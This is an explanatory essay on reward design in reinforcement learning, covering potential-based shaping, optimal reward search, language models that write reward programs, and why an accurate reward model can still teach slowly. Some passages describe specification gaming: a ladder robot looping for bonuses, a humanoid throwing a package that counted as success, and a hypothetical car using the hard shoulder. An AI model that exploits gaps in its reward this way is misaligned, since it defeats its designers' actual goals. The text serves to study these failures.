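Suppose the robot on the three-rung ladder gets a fixed bonus for each climb and no penalty for letting go. With a bonus of 1, always climbing is worth 3.5, but climbing two rungs and letting go, over and over forever, is worth 7.0. With a bonus of 0.15, always climbing is the best policy again, worth 1.22, while the loop is worth 1.05. The small bonus is safe on this ladder if the designer cares only about the best policy. But it still distorts the ranking of the other policies. Choosing each action by coin toss reaches the top and is worth 0.88,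 yet it now ranks below the loop, which never reaches the top.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that in any non-trivial environment some bonuses preserve the optimal policies without being differences of potential. With a difference of potentials, however, the designer can be sure that the bonus preserves the optimal policies without knowing the transitions or the original reward.

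### Twenty steps without a mistake

On the twenty-rung ladder, where one wrong move sends it back to the start, a robot choosing at random gets all twenty moves right about once in a million attempts.

Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal value function as the potential when it is known. Here the value of standing on rung $h$ is $0.9^{19-h}$, because a perfect climber still has to take $19-h$ steps before the one that earns the reward. With this potential, the shaped rewards are:

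| Position | Potential | Reward for climbing | Reward for letting go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.14 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Rung 5 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Rung 10 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Rung 15 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Rung 19 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.88 |

The right move has the better immediate reward at every step. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, starts with every action's value estimated at −0.05, always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties with a coin toss. Climbing raises the estimate for the action taken and falling lowers it, so the robot makes at most one mistake on each rung. A mistake on rung $h$ uses one action, and climbing back takes another $h$. The robot reaches the top after 125 actions on average and never needs more than 230, whereas random play needs about 2.1 million.

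Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove that this works in every environment. With the optimal value function $V^*$ as the potential, the average immediate reward for an action is

$$Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a'),$$

which is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. The learner never has to work out which of its earlier moves caused a later success, because each mistake costs it something at once.

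But to use this potential, the designer must already know how well a perfect climber does from each rung. A designer who also knows where each action leads can work out the best policy from that, without training anything. The potential would still help an agent that doesn't know which of two unlabelled buttons makes it climb. Zou and colleagues point out that the optimal values aren't directly available, so they learn an approximate potential from a set of similar tasks and apply it to a new one.

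A rougher guess can also be useful. Suppose the designer knows only that higher is better, and sets the potential of rung $h$ to $h/20$. Climbing still beats letting go at every rung. But the reward for climbing falls from 0.045 on the ground to 0 on rung 9 and −0.03 on rung 15. Each climb adds 0.05 to the potential, but discounting takes 10% off the new potential, and that loss grows with height. If a learner's estimates start at 0, a negative reward pulls its estimate for climbing below its estimate for the untried action of letting go, so it lets go.

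*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that any continuous potential gives some small moves a reward with the wrong sign, and recommends potentials that grow exponentially. A step towards the goal earns a positive reward if it multiplies the potential by more than $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.11 on the ladder. The optimal values grow by exactly $1/\gamma$ from one rung to the next, which is why a correct climb earns 0.

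### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora showed that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. One learner starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping rewards in addition to the ordinary reward. A second starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives only the ordinary reward. If both go through the same experience, they make identical updates.

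This is because the two learners correct their estimates by the same amount after moving from $s$ to $s'$. The shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the first learner's error. The second learner's estimate for the next state is higher by $\Phi(s')$, which the update multiplies by $\gamma$, and its current estimate, which the update subtracts, is higher by $\Phi(s)$, so its error changes by the same amount. The two learners' estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Most ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for those actions, and with these methods the two learners also behave identically.

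Shaping therefore gives this kind of learner no advantage over better starting values. Wiewiora recommends that designers who keep a separate estimate for each state put the potential into the starting values instead. This is harder with a neural network, because its initial outputs depend on random weights, so shaping may still be more convenient there.

The equivalence also explains how a poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose estimates start below the true values may take exponential time to find a goal. If the estimates start above the true values, the time is polynomial in deterministic environments, because the estimate for an action falls when its result is worse than expected, which makes untried actions look better by comparison.

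Müller and Kudenko tested different starting values for the learner's estimates on a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal value function as the potential. When the estimates started at −1 or at 1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, but the learner took a long time to settle because untried actions looked as good as correct ones. Starting 0.01 below the value of the best actions solved this problem.

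They explain the results by the first update to each estimate, which raises the estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting value. If the ladder robot's estimates start at −1, this threshold is −0.1. The shaped reward for letting go on the ground is −0.01, so the estimate for letting go rises and the robot keeps choosing it. The robot stays on the ground until a random exploratory action makes it climb, even though it is receiving the best possible shaping reward.

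### Adding a constant

Designers often can't choose a neural network's starting estimates, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. They add $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds $b$ to the reward of every step that doesn't end the attempt, without changing the preferences between non-terminal states. Setting $b=(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}-r$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward for a step, cancels the mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimates $Q_{\text{init}}$.

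In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they used the distance to the goal as the potential and tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, the learner reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching $b$, even though all of these potentials preserve the same policy ordering and rank the cells the same way.

The correction causes a problem when an attempt ends. In a second version of the grid, each step gave a reward of −1, so $b$ had to be about 1. With a discount of 0.95, this lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by about 20, so the agent gets a bonus of about 20 for any ending. Training attempts also ended after 250 steps, wherever the agent was. Some runs got stuck moving in and out of the cell where an earlier attempt had timed out, while others quickly found the goal.

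Müller and Kudenko also tested neural networks on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, the agent must build up speed to drive a car out of a valley, and it loses 1 per step. Setting $b$ to 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts, and 0 was the only other value that solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent gains 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, values of 0 or below sped up learning, but every positive value kept performance close to zero. This is likely because positive values make the potentials negative, so dropping the pole earns a large immediate bonus. The theorem guarantees that this bonus exactly balances what the agent would have collected by continuing, but the agent has no estimate of that at the start of training.

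### Endings, advice and changing potentials

The proof requires the last potential term to vanish, and Forbes and colleagues describe how this requirement fails when attempts stop after a fixed time. Suppose the robot has only ten actions on the twenty-rung ladder. No policy can reach the top, so all are worth 0 under the original reward. With the potential $h/20$, a robot that climbs at every step finishes on rung 10 and gains $0.9^{10}\times0.5$, or about 0.17, from shaping, while one that stays on the ground gains 0. The usual fix, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to 0 at the final step, wherever the agent is.

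A designer may want to recommend actions as well as states. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan allowed this in 2003 with a potential $\Phi(s,a)$. The optimal value of each action then falls by its own potential, so the best action can change. To undo this, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back whenever it chooses an action.

In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training. The terms still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the one added when it arrived. But shaping is no longer equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates, because those can't include later changes in the potential.

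A 2015 method by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions. It accepted any advice from an expert and learned a matching action-dependent potential during training. The method was supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged as long as the potential started at 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is wrong, because the agent has to correct for the current potential, not the initial one. In a two-by-two grid with advice that led away from the goal, the original method never found the best policy, even with more exploration.

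The corrected method did find it, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential keeps falling as the agent learns from positive advice. The correction therefore subtracts more from a recommended action than the earlier shaping had added, which discourages the action. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence only the choice of actions, with a weight that declines to 0. With good advice, this sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole, and bad advice did no lasting damage.

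Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried several goal-preserving methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent seldom scores without encouragement to explore. The usual encouragement is a bonus for unfamiliar screens, which can distract the agent from scoring. One method makes this bonus potential-based by cancelling it with a penalty at the end of the attempt, but agents trained this way never scored a point. Because later rewards count for less, the penalty has to be much larger than the bonus. With a discount of 0.99 and an attempt of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last.

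Taking the bonus back after a single step avoided the explosion, but agents trained this way still scored lower than agents with the plain bonus. Gradually reducing the bonus to 0 worked well at first, but performance fell sharply as the bonus neared 0 halfway through training.

Their own method, which isn't potential-based, separately estimates the score and the bonuses each action will bring. It adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions look better than the agent's current policy. A version that phased in this adjustment outperformed the plain bonus in a comparison with 20 runs of each. The proof that the method preserves the best policies assumes that training ends in a stable policy and that the estimates are good, so its guarantee, unlike the 1999 theorem's, depends on the learner.

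*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of the reward's adaptation relates to the learner's stability. Even when a proof shows that the best policy stays the same at every moment, a learner may still be unable to keep up with the changing reward.

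### A wrong potential and a wrong reward

Because a potential can't change the goal, it can come from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked small AI models that handle images and text which of two pictures showed a robot arm closer to completing a task. They fitted scores to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, as in RLHF, but used the scores as a potential. They kept the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns 1, would still bring a positive reward.

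The labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, where always choosing the same side would give 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. The potential still sped up learning compared with the plain reward for success, though only slightly in the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. In the button-pressing task, where the labels were 59% accurate, it beat a detailed reward designed by people.

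For comparison, the researchers added scores learned from the models' preferences directly to the success reward. This worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others, where the agent could settle on a worse policy. Errors in the scores can change what the agent should do when the scores are added as a reward, but can only slow learning when they are used as a potential.

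The researchers also replaced the AI model with artificial labels of known accuracy in a door-opening task, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. More accurate labels led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, agents started badly but still learned to open the door and eventually outperformed agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2026) suggest that even misguided exploration may be more efficient than none. In a harder environment, though, a potential that steers the agent away from the goal could delay success far beyond any practical amount of training.

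### Agreement about the goal is not enough

Suppose raters watch two complete attempts on the twenty-rung ladder and choose the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices depend on the difference between the returns. Shaping shifts both returns by the same constant, so the plain and shaped rewards predict the same choices, and we can't distinguish the two rewards however many such comparisons we collect. Yet a simple learner needs about 125 actions with the shaped reward and millions with the plain one.

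Demonstrations of perfect behaviour have the same problem, since both rewards make the same policies optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that combining several sources of data can remove some ambiguity about a reward. Comparisons of unfinished attempts, for example, carry information about potentials, because the total reward for an attempt that stops in a promising state includes that state's potential. The raters then have to judge how promising the state is, which may be harder than judging a finished attempt.

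Which of these rewards the fitting procedure returns doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the raters value, but it matters a great deal to someone training an agent. Developers face the same choice when they score the steps of a language model's answer as well as the result. Two reward models can rank every policy identically and still differ greatly in how long an agent takes to learn from them. Checking a reward model against human choices tests the ranking but not the learning time.

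### The songbird

Shaping assumes that one reward can guide all of an agent's decisions. *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a case where this assumption causes trouble. A young bird has to learn its song, and a fixed mechanism in its brain evaluates how good the song sounds. The obvious reward is higher for better singing, which teaches the bird which throat movements to repeat.

But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food. Suppose an hour of foraging earns a reward of 0.5, and an hour of singing earns a reward equal to the song's quality, from 0 to 1. A beginner who sings at 0.2 will go foraging and never improve, while an expert who sings at 0.9 will practise all day. The reward teaches birds to sing well when they practise, but it discourages beginners, who need the most practice, from practising.

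Byrnes considers rewarding improvement instead. This reward is a difference of potentials without discounting, with song quality as the potential, so a bird can't get extra reward by singing badly and then recovering. But a bird that improves very slowly gets almost no reward for each hour of practice, even though it should continue. A larger reward for improvement would keep that bird practising, but to choose the right size, the designer would have to know in advance how fast the bird learns.

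Byrnes's solution uses two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the singing is bad. Byrnes says songbirds evolved the same arrangement, citing a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg on the songbird brain. The second reward would be absurd as a statement of the goal, since it is highest when the song is worst. It works because the part that receives it can only decide whether to practise and can't make the song worse.

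## Learners that do better with a reward that is not the goal

The songbird's reward for practising is a poor measure of its song, so a designer has to judge such a reward by something else. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) judge a reward by the behaviour it produces. They let an agent learn from each candidate reward over its lifetime, score its behaviour with a separate measure, and keep the reward whose agent scored best. They base this on evolution, which selects animals for having offspring but rewards them for eating. Sorg applied the idea to engineering under the name "optimal reward problem", using the designer's goal as the separate measure.

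### One search inside another

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the best reward for an agent $A$ as

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{M\sim P}\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

In the inner part, the agent learns in environment $M$ by trying to maximise the reward $r$. This produces a history $h$ of its whole life, including its early mistakes. The function $F$ scores that history, for example by counting meals. The two averages allow for chance and for the range $P$ of environments the agent may face. The outer search compares these average scores for every reward in the set $\mathcal R$.

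If $\mathcal R$ includes the goal itself as a reward, the best reward can't do worse than the goal. In the formula, $F$ represents the goal and $r$ teaches this particular agent, so $r$ doesn't have to represent the goal. Since $F$ isn't used for teaching, it can depend on the whole history, or even on things the agent can't observe.

### Water, boxes and bait

In both of the 2009 experiments, a Q-learning agent lived in a six-by-six grid that walls divided into four rooms. In the first, one corner held food and another held water, and the corners differed from life to life. Each meal kept hunger away for one step and scored 1. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

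| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is the 0.04 between the two hungry states, which made drinking worthwhile in itself. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst. But the penalty had to be small, because agents with a large one drank so much that they ate too rarely.

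In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave 0.3 or 0.5 for a meal, −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box and −0.05 in every other hungry state, so opening an empty box was slightly better than doing nothing. With this reward, the agent practised opening empty boxes and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn to get food from the boxes.

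In an experiment by Sorg, the best reward contradicted the goal. Eating a worm scored 0.04 and eating a fish scored 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Below about 12,000 steps, the agent had no time to learn to fish, and the best reward was slightly positive for eating worms and zero for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, and the best reward was high for eating worms and negative for eating fish. From 26,000 steps, the best reward was positive for eating fish and negative for eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait.

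For comparison, Sorg also tested agents whose reward was the goal itself plus whichever constant worked best. These agents needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before they benefited from fishing. Even with longer lifetimes, they scored about 450 points less than agents with the best reward, which scored up to about 3,000.

### Making up for a limit

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a different reward helps because it compensates for something the agent can't do. They tested this with a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The bird learned a model of the grid and planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

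The bird never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead. A bird that planned only three or four steps often saw no worm within reach, so every action looked equally good and it wandered. To encourage it to search places it hadn't visited recently, the researchers added a bonus of $1-1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. They chose the weights of the worm and the bonus separately for each planning depth. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further.

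Other birds could plan any number of steps ahead but had poor memories or wrong models. The first couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. The second couldn't tell apart two cells inside a dark room in the middle of its grid. The third had a model that didn't account for a strong fan blowing it away from the worm. The table gives the average number of worms per 10,000 steps.

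| Limit | Random moves | Worms as the only reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets where it has looked | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Can't tell two dark cells apart | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Ignores the fan's effect | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The reference agent in the first row remembers where it has looked. In the other two rows, the reference agent is the best one that avoids the troublesome cells. With worms as its only reward, the forgetful bird did far worse than chance, because its model predicted worms where the bird had once found them, and the bird kept waiting there. The bird in the dark room kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward there penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong, so it took the long way round. The same reward worked nearly as well in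 the grid with the fan, where the bird caught 782 worms per 10,000 steps.

The researchers also tried a standard control problem that they hadn't designed, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm above a line. A bonus for the height of the arm's tip sped up learning at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

Let $J^*$ be the highest average score that any way of acting can achieve under the designer's goal. An agent without limits achieves $J^*$ when the goal is its reward. No other reward can raise its score above $J^*$, so searching for a better one cannot help. The first bird's results fit this argument, since the worm alone was the best reward at planning depths of eight or more.

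An agent "without limits" must have unlimited computing power and also learn as efficiently as its information allows. A Q-learning agent with unlimited computing power can therefore still benefit from a different reward. A short life, as in the fishing experiment, does not count as a limit if the agent already makes the best use of every step.

Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would favor a desire to have as many descendants as possible over desires for food and sex. Because people don't, evolution favors having the intermediate desires as well.

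### When the agent improves

Potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing which policy is best. The optimal reward problem also allows rewards that change the best policy, so a reward that suits a limited agent may lead a more capable one away from the goal.

Suppose a robot in a long corridor has 20 moves. A prize worth 2 to the designer lies ten steps to its left, and a prize worth 10 lies twenty steps to its right. The attempt ends when the robot takes either prize. It goes for the most reward within its planning range and moves at random if there is none. With a range of five steps, it reaches the small prize about 21% of the time and almost never reaches the large one.

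The designer may add one bonus, which the robot can collect once. The best place for it is five steps to the left. The robot sees it from the start, walks to it, and from there sees the small prize. A bonus on the right would still leave the large prize out of range. These are the designer's average scores, which don't count the bonus:

| Planning range | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
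| 5 steps | 0.42 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 steps | 10 | 10 | 2 |

With a bonus of 9, the far-sighted robot earns 11 by going left and 10 by going right, so it goes left and takes the small prize. A search that uses only the short-sighted robot can't detect this problem, because it gives bonuses of 1 and 9 the same score.

If the robot had to give the bonus back when the attempt ended, the bonus would be a form of potential-based shaping. Going left would be worth 2 in total and going right 10, whatever the size of the bonus. A bonus of 1 would still lead the short-sighted robot to the small prize. A designer should therefore use a potential when it can provide the same help.

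Shaping with a potential would not have helped the forgetful bird, which had already found the best policy according to its model. Shaping preserves the best policy in every model, even a wrong one like the bird's, so the bird would have kept waiting in the same places. The bonus for neglected actions worked because it changed which policy was best. Singh and colleagues conclude that shaping can't produce the lasting change in behaviour that this agent needs.

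In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) add that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update in policy gradient methods and can make the updates noisier. Their alternative learns how to combine the goal reward with a designer's bonus. An inner algorithm trains the agent on a weighted combination of the two, and an outer algorithm adjusts the weights using only the goal reward. If the bonus makes the agent worse at the goal, the outer algorithm can reduce the bonus's weight to 0.

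One way to protect against outdated bonuses is to change the reward as the agent learns. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life. In one method from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an expert tailors the reward to the learner's current policy. But this expert already knows the best policy, so training the learner may be unnecessary.

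### Language models that write rewards

The early searches could try thousands of rewards because each was a few numbers and the environments were tiny. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better rewards. Language models can now write a reward as a short program and revise it after training.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds explicitly on the 2009 formulation. Its system gives a written instruction to GPT-5, which splits it into subtasks and writes several reward programs. The system trains a simulated robot on each program. GPT-5 then uses videos of the results to score each subtask, keeps the best program and rewrites it to correct the failures. This repeats for five rounds, with four or eight candidate programs in each.

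The researchers measured how often the robots succeeded and used GPT-4.1 to rate, from videos, how well the robots followed the instruction. On 12 tabletop tasks, such as inserting a plug, robots trained with the system's rewards succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 74% for those trained with detailed rewards written by people and 17% for those rewarded only for success. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using training statistics but not videos, reached 87%.

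The two systems differed more on four humanoid tasks. The new system's robots succeeded 42% of the time and Eureka's slightly more often, but for following the instruction, the new system's robots were rated 0.70 out of 1 and Eureka's 0.47. In one task, the robot had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka's reward taught it to throw the package. The new system's early rewards taught it to lean on the package with its torso, which always succeeded but was rated only 0.30. After GPT-5 changed the reward to require contact with both hands, the rating rose to 0.68.

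The system still has trouble when the rewards for different subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues also point out that every candidate requires a full training run, so one humanoid task takes 40 runs. In a test on two tasks, reducing the number of candidates per round from eight to one lowered the success rate from 100% to 20%.

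*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines rewards that a language model writes in a single attempt for grid puzzles with keys and doors. The two most common failures were "reward flooding" and misunderstanding what the functions in the puzzle's code do. Using training results to diagnose and revise the reward raised performance from 2.3% to 97.6% on one puzzle and from 31.2% to 86.7% on another, although results varied widely between runs. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, a language model writes the parts of the reward and a numerical search sets their weights. The paper reports better rewards and a more efficient search than existing methods across 35 tasks.

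### The search still needs a goal

All these methods need a measure of success before the search starts. A critic can fairly object that they move the problem of stating the goal from $r$ to $F$ without solving it. Sorg treats this problem as separate and assumes that designers know their own preferences, but he also describes how designers can be wrong about them. For example, someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find that it drives on the hard shoulder, because nothing in the reward discourages that. If the same incomplete measure were used as $F$, the search would favour rewards that teach the car to use the shoulder whenever it saves time.

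The thrown package is a real example. It counted as a success because it reached the target, and a better search for rewards would not have ruled out throwing if it used the same measure.

Defenders can reply that $F$ is easier to write than a reward that both represents the goal and teaches it. A person who can't say how each movement of a humanoid's arms should affect its reward can still tell from a video whether the humanoid pushed or threw a package. Using $F$ saves work when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can guide a learner towards it. It doesn't help when nobody can reliably judge whether an attempt met the goal, even after watching all of it.

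Using a model as the judge saves human effort but adds another source of error. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of 40 trained robots tends to favour those the judge overrates. Lee and colleagues used different models for the search and for the final ratings, which can expose some of these errors but not the ones both models make. Cardenoso (2025) notes that automated reward design still generally depends on human-written measures, and proposes generating the measure automatically too. Someone would then have to check that the generated measure matches the goal.

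## A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Judging a reward by training an agent on it takes one training run per candidate. Language model developers usually check a reward model without training an agent, by measuring its accuracy. They take pairs of outputs that people or a trusted model have already compared, and calculate how often the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Most public benchmarks for reward models measure this accuracy.

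*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still teach a language model arbitrarily slowly. This can happen because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r$ the reward model and $x$ a prompt. The accuracy of $r$ on $x$ is the probability, over pairs of outputs $y$ and $y'$ from some chosen source, that

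$$\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big).$$

Only the signs count, so a lead of 0.001 is as good as a lead of 1.

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs that the current policy $\pi$ is likely to write for the prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two outputs that the policy writes independently:

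$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Unlike accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, this depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

Suppose Alice asks a language model to summarise an article, and it can write three different summaries:

| Summary | Probability | True reward | Compressed reward |
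|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Misses the main point | 79.99% | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the summaries in the same order, so the compressed reward is 100% accurate. But the only summaries it scores clearly differently from the rest are the gibberish ones, which the model almost never writes. The reward variance is about 0.10 under the true reward and 0.0001 under the compressed one.

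### Why the gradient shrinks

The simplest kind of policy is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each output, called a logit. The higher an output's logit, the more probable the output. If $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, the gradient of that average with respect to the logit of output $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big).$$

For the accurate summary, this is $0.2\times0.64=0.128$ under the true reward and $0.2\times0.0081=0.0016$ under the compressed one. With the same step size, training with the compressed reward therefore takes about 80 times as long to make the accurate summary the usual one.

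A real language model shares its parameters $\theta$ across all outputs, but its gradient still depends on how far scores lie from their average. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r(x)\big\|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big\|^2}.$$

The second factor describes how sensitive the language model's probabilities are to its parameters and doesn't involve the reward. If the first factor is close to 0, the gradient is too, no matter how accurate the reward is.

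Razin and colleagues use a similar bound, with the cube root of the variance instead of the square root. They divide the outputs into two groups. Outputs with scores near the average each contribute little, and outputs with scores far from it must be rare when the variance is low.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. The paper shows that it can't, because the variance's growth rate is at most a constant times the variance to the 4/3 power. A variance that starts low therefore stays low for a long time, which keeps the gradient small.

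### Three theorems

The first theorem gives a minimum training time. Let $V$ be the reward variance for the starting model, averaged over the training prompts, and let $t$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount. Then

$$t\ \ge\ C\cdot V^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum length of an output and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. The bound holds whether we measure the rise with the reward model or with the true reward. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten.

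Learning can take much longer than this minimum. In the summary example, the compressed reward raises the minimum about tenfold but the actual time about eightyfold. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that high variance makes learning fast, or that what the model learns is good.

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy and prompt. One has perfect accuracy, and the other ranks at most a share $2/|\mathcal Y|$ of pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 outputs, that is 0.2%. Under the accurate reward, the time to reach a given improvement in the true reward can be as long as one likes. Under the inaccurate one, it is at most of the order of

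$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)},$$

where $y^+$ is an output good enough to deliver the improvement.

Razin and colleagues construct the accurate reward by keeping the outputs in the right order but compressing all the scores into an interval of width $1/T$. The minimum time then grows in proportion to $T$. The inaccurate reward gives $y^+$, a good output, a score of 1 and every other output a score near 0, with the other outputs in reverse order. Nearly all its rankings are wrong, but training shifts probability to $y^+$ because its score is far above the rest.

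The inaccurate reward succeeds because it scores that output correctly, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate rewards. A more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some rewards teach quickly and others slowly.

The third theorem shows that the better of two rewards can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a problem has two good proofs, one algebraic and one geometric. One reward gives 1 to the algebraic proof and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for the geometric proof. A model that writes the algebraic proof 10% of the time and the geometric one once in a million attempts has a reward variance of 0.36 under the first reward and 0.000004 under the second, so it learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would learn faster from the second reward.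 The starting policies in the theorem have the same average true reward, so the difference doesn't come from one model being more capable.

The first theorem applies to any language model that writes token by token and computes its probabilities in the usual way. The other two cover only tabular policies, because their proofs must show that some reward teaches quickly, which is hard to prove for a neural network. All three assume exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs.

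### Training Pythia with seven rewards

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first trained on example answers. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgement so that they could calculate the true reward. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several answers to each prompt. They used 80% of the examples to train reward models and kept 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning.

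The experiment compared seven rewards. Five were reward models trained on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. They differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the output pairs came from Pythia itself rather than UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which leaves the ranking of outputs for each prompt unchanged but nearly removes the gaps between their scores on those prompts. The seventh was unmodified ArmoRM.

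| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

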